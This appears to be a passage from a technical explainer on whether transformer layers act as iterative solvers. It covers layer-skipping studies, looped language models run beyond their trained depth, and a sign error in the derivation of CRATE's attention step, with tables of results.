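Gradual refinement does not prove that a network is running a solver. In the earlier problem with one unknown and A = 1, two four-layer networks that start from zero can produce the same estimates in different ways. Each layer of the first takes a gradient step of size ½, which moves the estimate halfway from its current value to b. The layers of the second add b/2, b/4, b/8 and b/16, regardless of the current estimate. With b = 1, both networks produce 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. They also agree at every layer for every other b, so no readout during a normal run could distinguish them.

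They differ when someone removes the second layer.

| Network | Layer 3 adds, normally | Layer 3 adds, without layer 2 | Final estimate without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Fixed additions | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.6875 |

When a layer is removed, a later gradient step responds to the larger remaining error and partly compensates for the missing layer, while a fixed addition stays the same. Both networks still give a usable answer, so checking only for that does not distinguish them well. Swapping layers distinguishes them even less, because order does not matter for fixed additions or for gradient steps on a quadratic.

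Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on school mathematics problems and recorded how much each later layer's addition to the residual stream changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed the later additions considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. The layers in the second half were still about as important as the earlier ones for predicting the next word. The researchers conclude that these later layers make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

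In this respect, the second half of the model looks more like the network with fixed additions. But a slow solver would be hard to rule out. If each step removes a tenth of the error, skipping one step changes the next by only 11%, compared with 100% in the table.

#### How language models use their depth

Several other measurements pointed to a change near the middle of the model. The layers' additions became much smaller relative to the residual stream. They had mostly pointed against it in the first half, which suggests erasing, but mostly reinforced it in the second. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later words in the text. The logit lens predictions began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. The logit lens result alone could reflect the readout, but the skipping experiments need no readout for the intermediate layers.

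If a model solved problems step by step through its layers, it should use later layers more on longer problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such pattern on questions that required combining more facts, or on harder competition mathematics. The samples were small, with 20 examples per difficulty level. On arithmetic problems with several operations, the model also did not process later operations in later layers than earlier ones.

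They also compared two models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, by training linear maps to predict the deep model's vectors from the shallow one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If each layer were one step of the same fixed rule, the tenth layer of one model should correspond to the tenth layer of the other. The deeper model seems to spread a similar computation over more, smaller steps. A solver with learned step sizes could also do this, but one with a fixed step size could not.

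Later studies found similar patterns in other models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed the underuse of depth in Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length, though it calls for better-validated measures. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) studied 26 models of protein sequences and structures and found that a subset of the layers often did most of the useful computation, while the others mainly refined the result incrementally.

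Training may be partly responsible. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and these models did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that shares parameters between layers.

### Looped models past their trained depth

Sharing weights between layers brings a transformer closer to an iterative algorithm. A looped language model passes its vectors through one block of layers several times before predicting each word. Each iteration ends at the same layer, so researchers can apply the model's own output step after any of them. They can also run more iterations than the model used in training.

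In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight such models. The Ouro models and LoopUS receive the prompt only at the start, so later iterations depend on it only through the current state. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo receive the prompt again at every iteration, begin from a random state, and are trained with varying numbers of iterations. The table shows how well the iterations predicted the next word piece, using five datasets for Ouro-2.6B and the two Thinking models and mathematics problems for the others.

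| Model | Iterations in training | Iterations in the test | Accuracy over the iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 6 | Peaks at 3 or 4; the two extra ones lower it from 0.605 to 0.580 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 6 | Peaks at 4 |
| Ouro-Thinking, both sizes | 4 | 6 | Peaks at 1 or 2 on most datasets |
| LoopUS | Up to 20 | 20 | Rises from 0.240 to 0.421 in one iteration, then stays flat |
| Huginn | 32 on average | 16 | Rises from 0.454 to 0.620, mostly by iteration 10 |
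| Parcae | 8 on average | 8 | Rises by 2 to 4 points, then stays flat |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 on average | 16 | Rises by 2 to 4 points, then stays flat |

Only the Ouro models ran past their trained depth, and their scores got worse there. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that base Ouro has learned a four-step pipeline. The two Thinking models, which have extra training in reasoning, got worse scores even within the trained range. These scores measure how well a model predicts the text of the prompt, not how well it solves the problem.

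The models that receive the prompt repeatedly look more like convergent solvers. For at least 98% of word pieces, their late updates were less than a quarter the size of the early ones. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise 50 times as large as the starting state, the rates of fluent answers, broken text and refusals hardly changed. In the other group, noise only four times as large as the starting state led to broken or unrelated text. The difference arises partly because the robust models were trained to start from random states and received the prompt repeatedly, like the maze-solving networks with recall.

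Even in these models, most iterations change little of the answer. In six of the eight, the first iteration settled 76% to 89% of the answer's tokens, and later iterations mainly increased the model's confidence in the same predictions. Huginn was the clearest exception. It needed 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to settle 90% of the tokens, and on arithmetic it changed its prediction more often when the numbers had more digits.

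Other work found similar drops in performance beyond the trained depth. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a plain loop with one that replaces the ordinary residual addition, running both for up to twice the trained number of iterations. In models with 191 million parameters, running eight iterations raised the loss by 0.454 with the plain loop and by 0.060 with the modified one. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes refining an initial prediction until it barely changes, as a deep equilibrium network does. It also cites evidence that the states of existing looped models converge to a fixed point for most words.

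Convergence alone does not identify the rule, since gradient descent, Newton's method and many maps with no name all converge to fixed points.

### CRATE and its stated objective

Researchers have to guess which quantity the layers of an ordinary language model might be lowering. CRATE, a transformer designed by unrolling, has a stated objective, sparse rate reduction, which favours vectors that are compact within each of several subspaces, spread out overall, and sparse. In each layer, an attention step is meant to make the vectors more compact and an ISTA-like step to make them sparser. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), which introduced CRATE, argues that every layer is interpretable because it is derived from this objective.

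Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, measured the objective in 12-layer versions of CRATE. Lower values are better. Before training, the objective fell almost steadily through the first nine layers and then rose. Training the models to classify small photographs from the CIFAR datasets raised the objective at nearly every layer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress the vectors too much and lose information needed for classification, so training works against the compression.

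*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that every layer of CRATE consistently lowers the measures of compactness and sparsity. Both findings can be true because the full objective also rewards vectors for being spread out overall, so it can rise while the compactness and sparsity terms fall. Training can also raise the values at every layer while they still fall from one layer to the next.

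Hu and colleagues also found a problem in the derivation. When they stacked 12 untrained attention steps without the sparsity step, the compactness measure got worse at every layer. The measure adds up logarithms of eigenvalues λ, and the derivation uses the approximation

log λ ≈ (λ − 1) − ½(λ − 1)².

It then drops the first term from the gradient to obtain something like attention. The remaining term falls as λ grows beyond 1, so a step that lowers this term raises log λ. The attention step therefore pushes the measure in the wrong direction.

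Reversing the sign of the attention step corrects this. Hu and colleagues trained the corrected version alongside three others.

| Version | Attention step | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As derived | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-N | Sign reversed | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-T | As derived, with the output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | As derived, with a freely trained output matrix | 86.67% | 62.40% |

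The correction helped, but the two versions that depart from the derivation for practical reasons did better. The standard CRATE is the most accurate, though Hu and colleagues say its free output matrix sacrifices mathematical interpretability.

The objective was still useful for comparing trained models. Across versions and training settings, models with lower objective values tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss (rank correlation 0.445). Adding the objective to the training loss also raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points.
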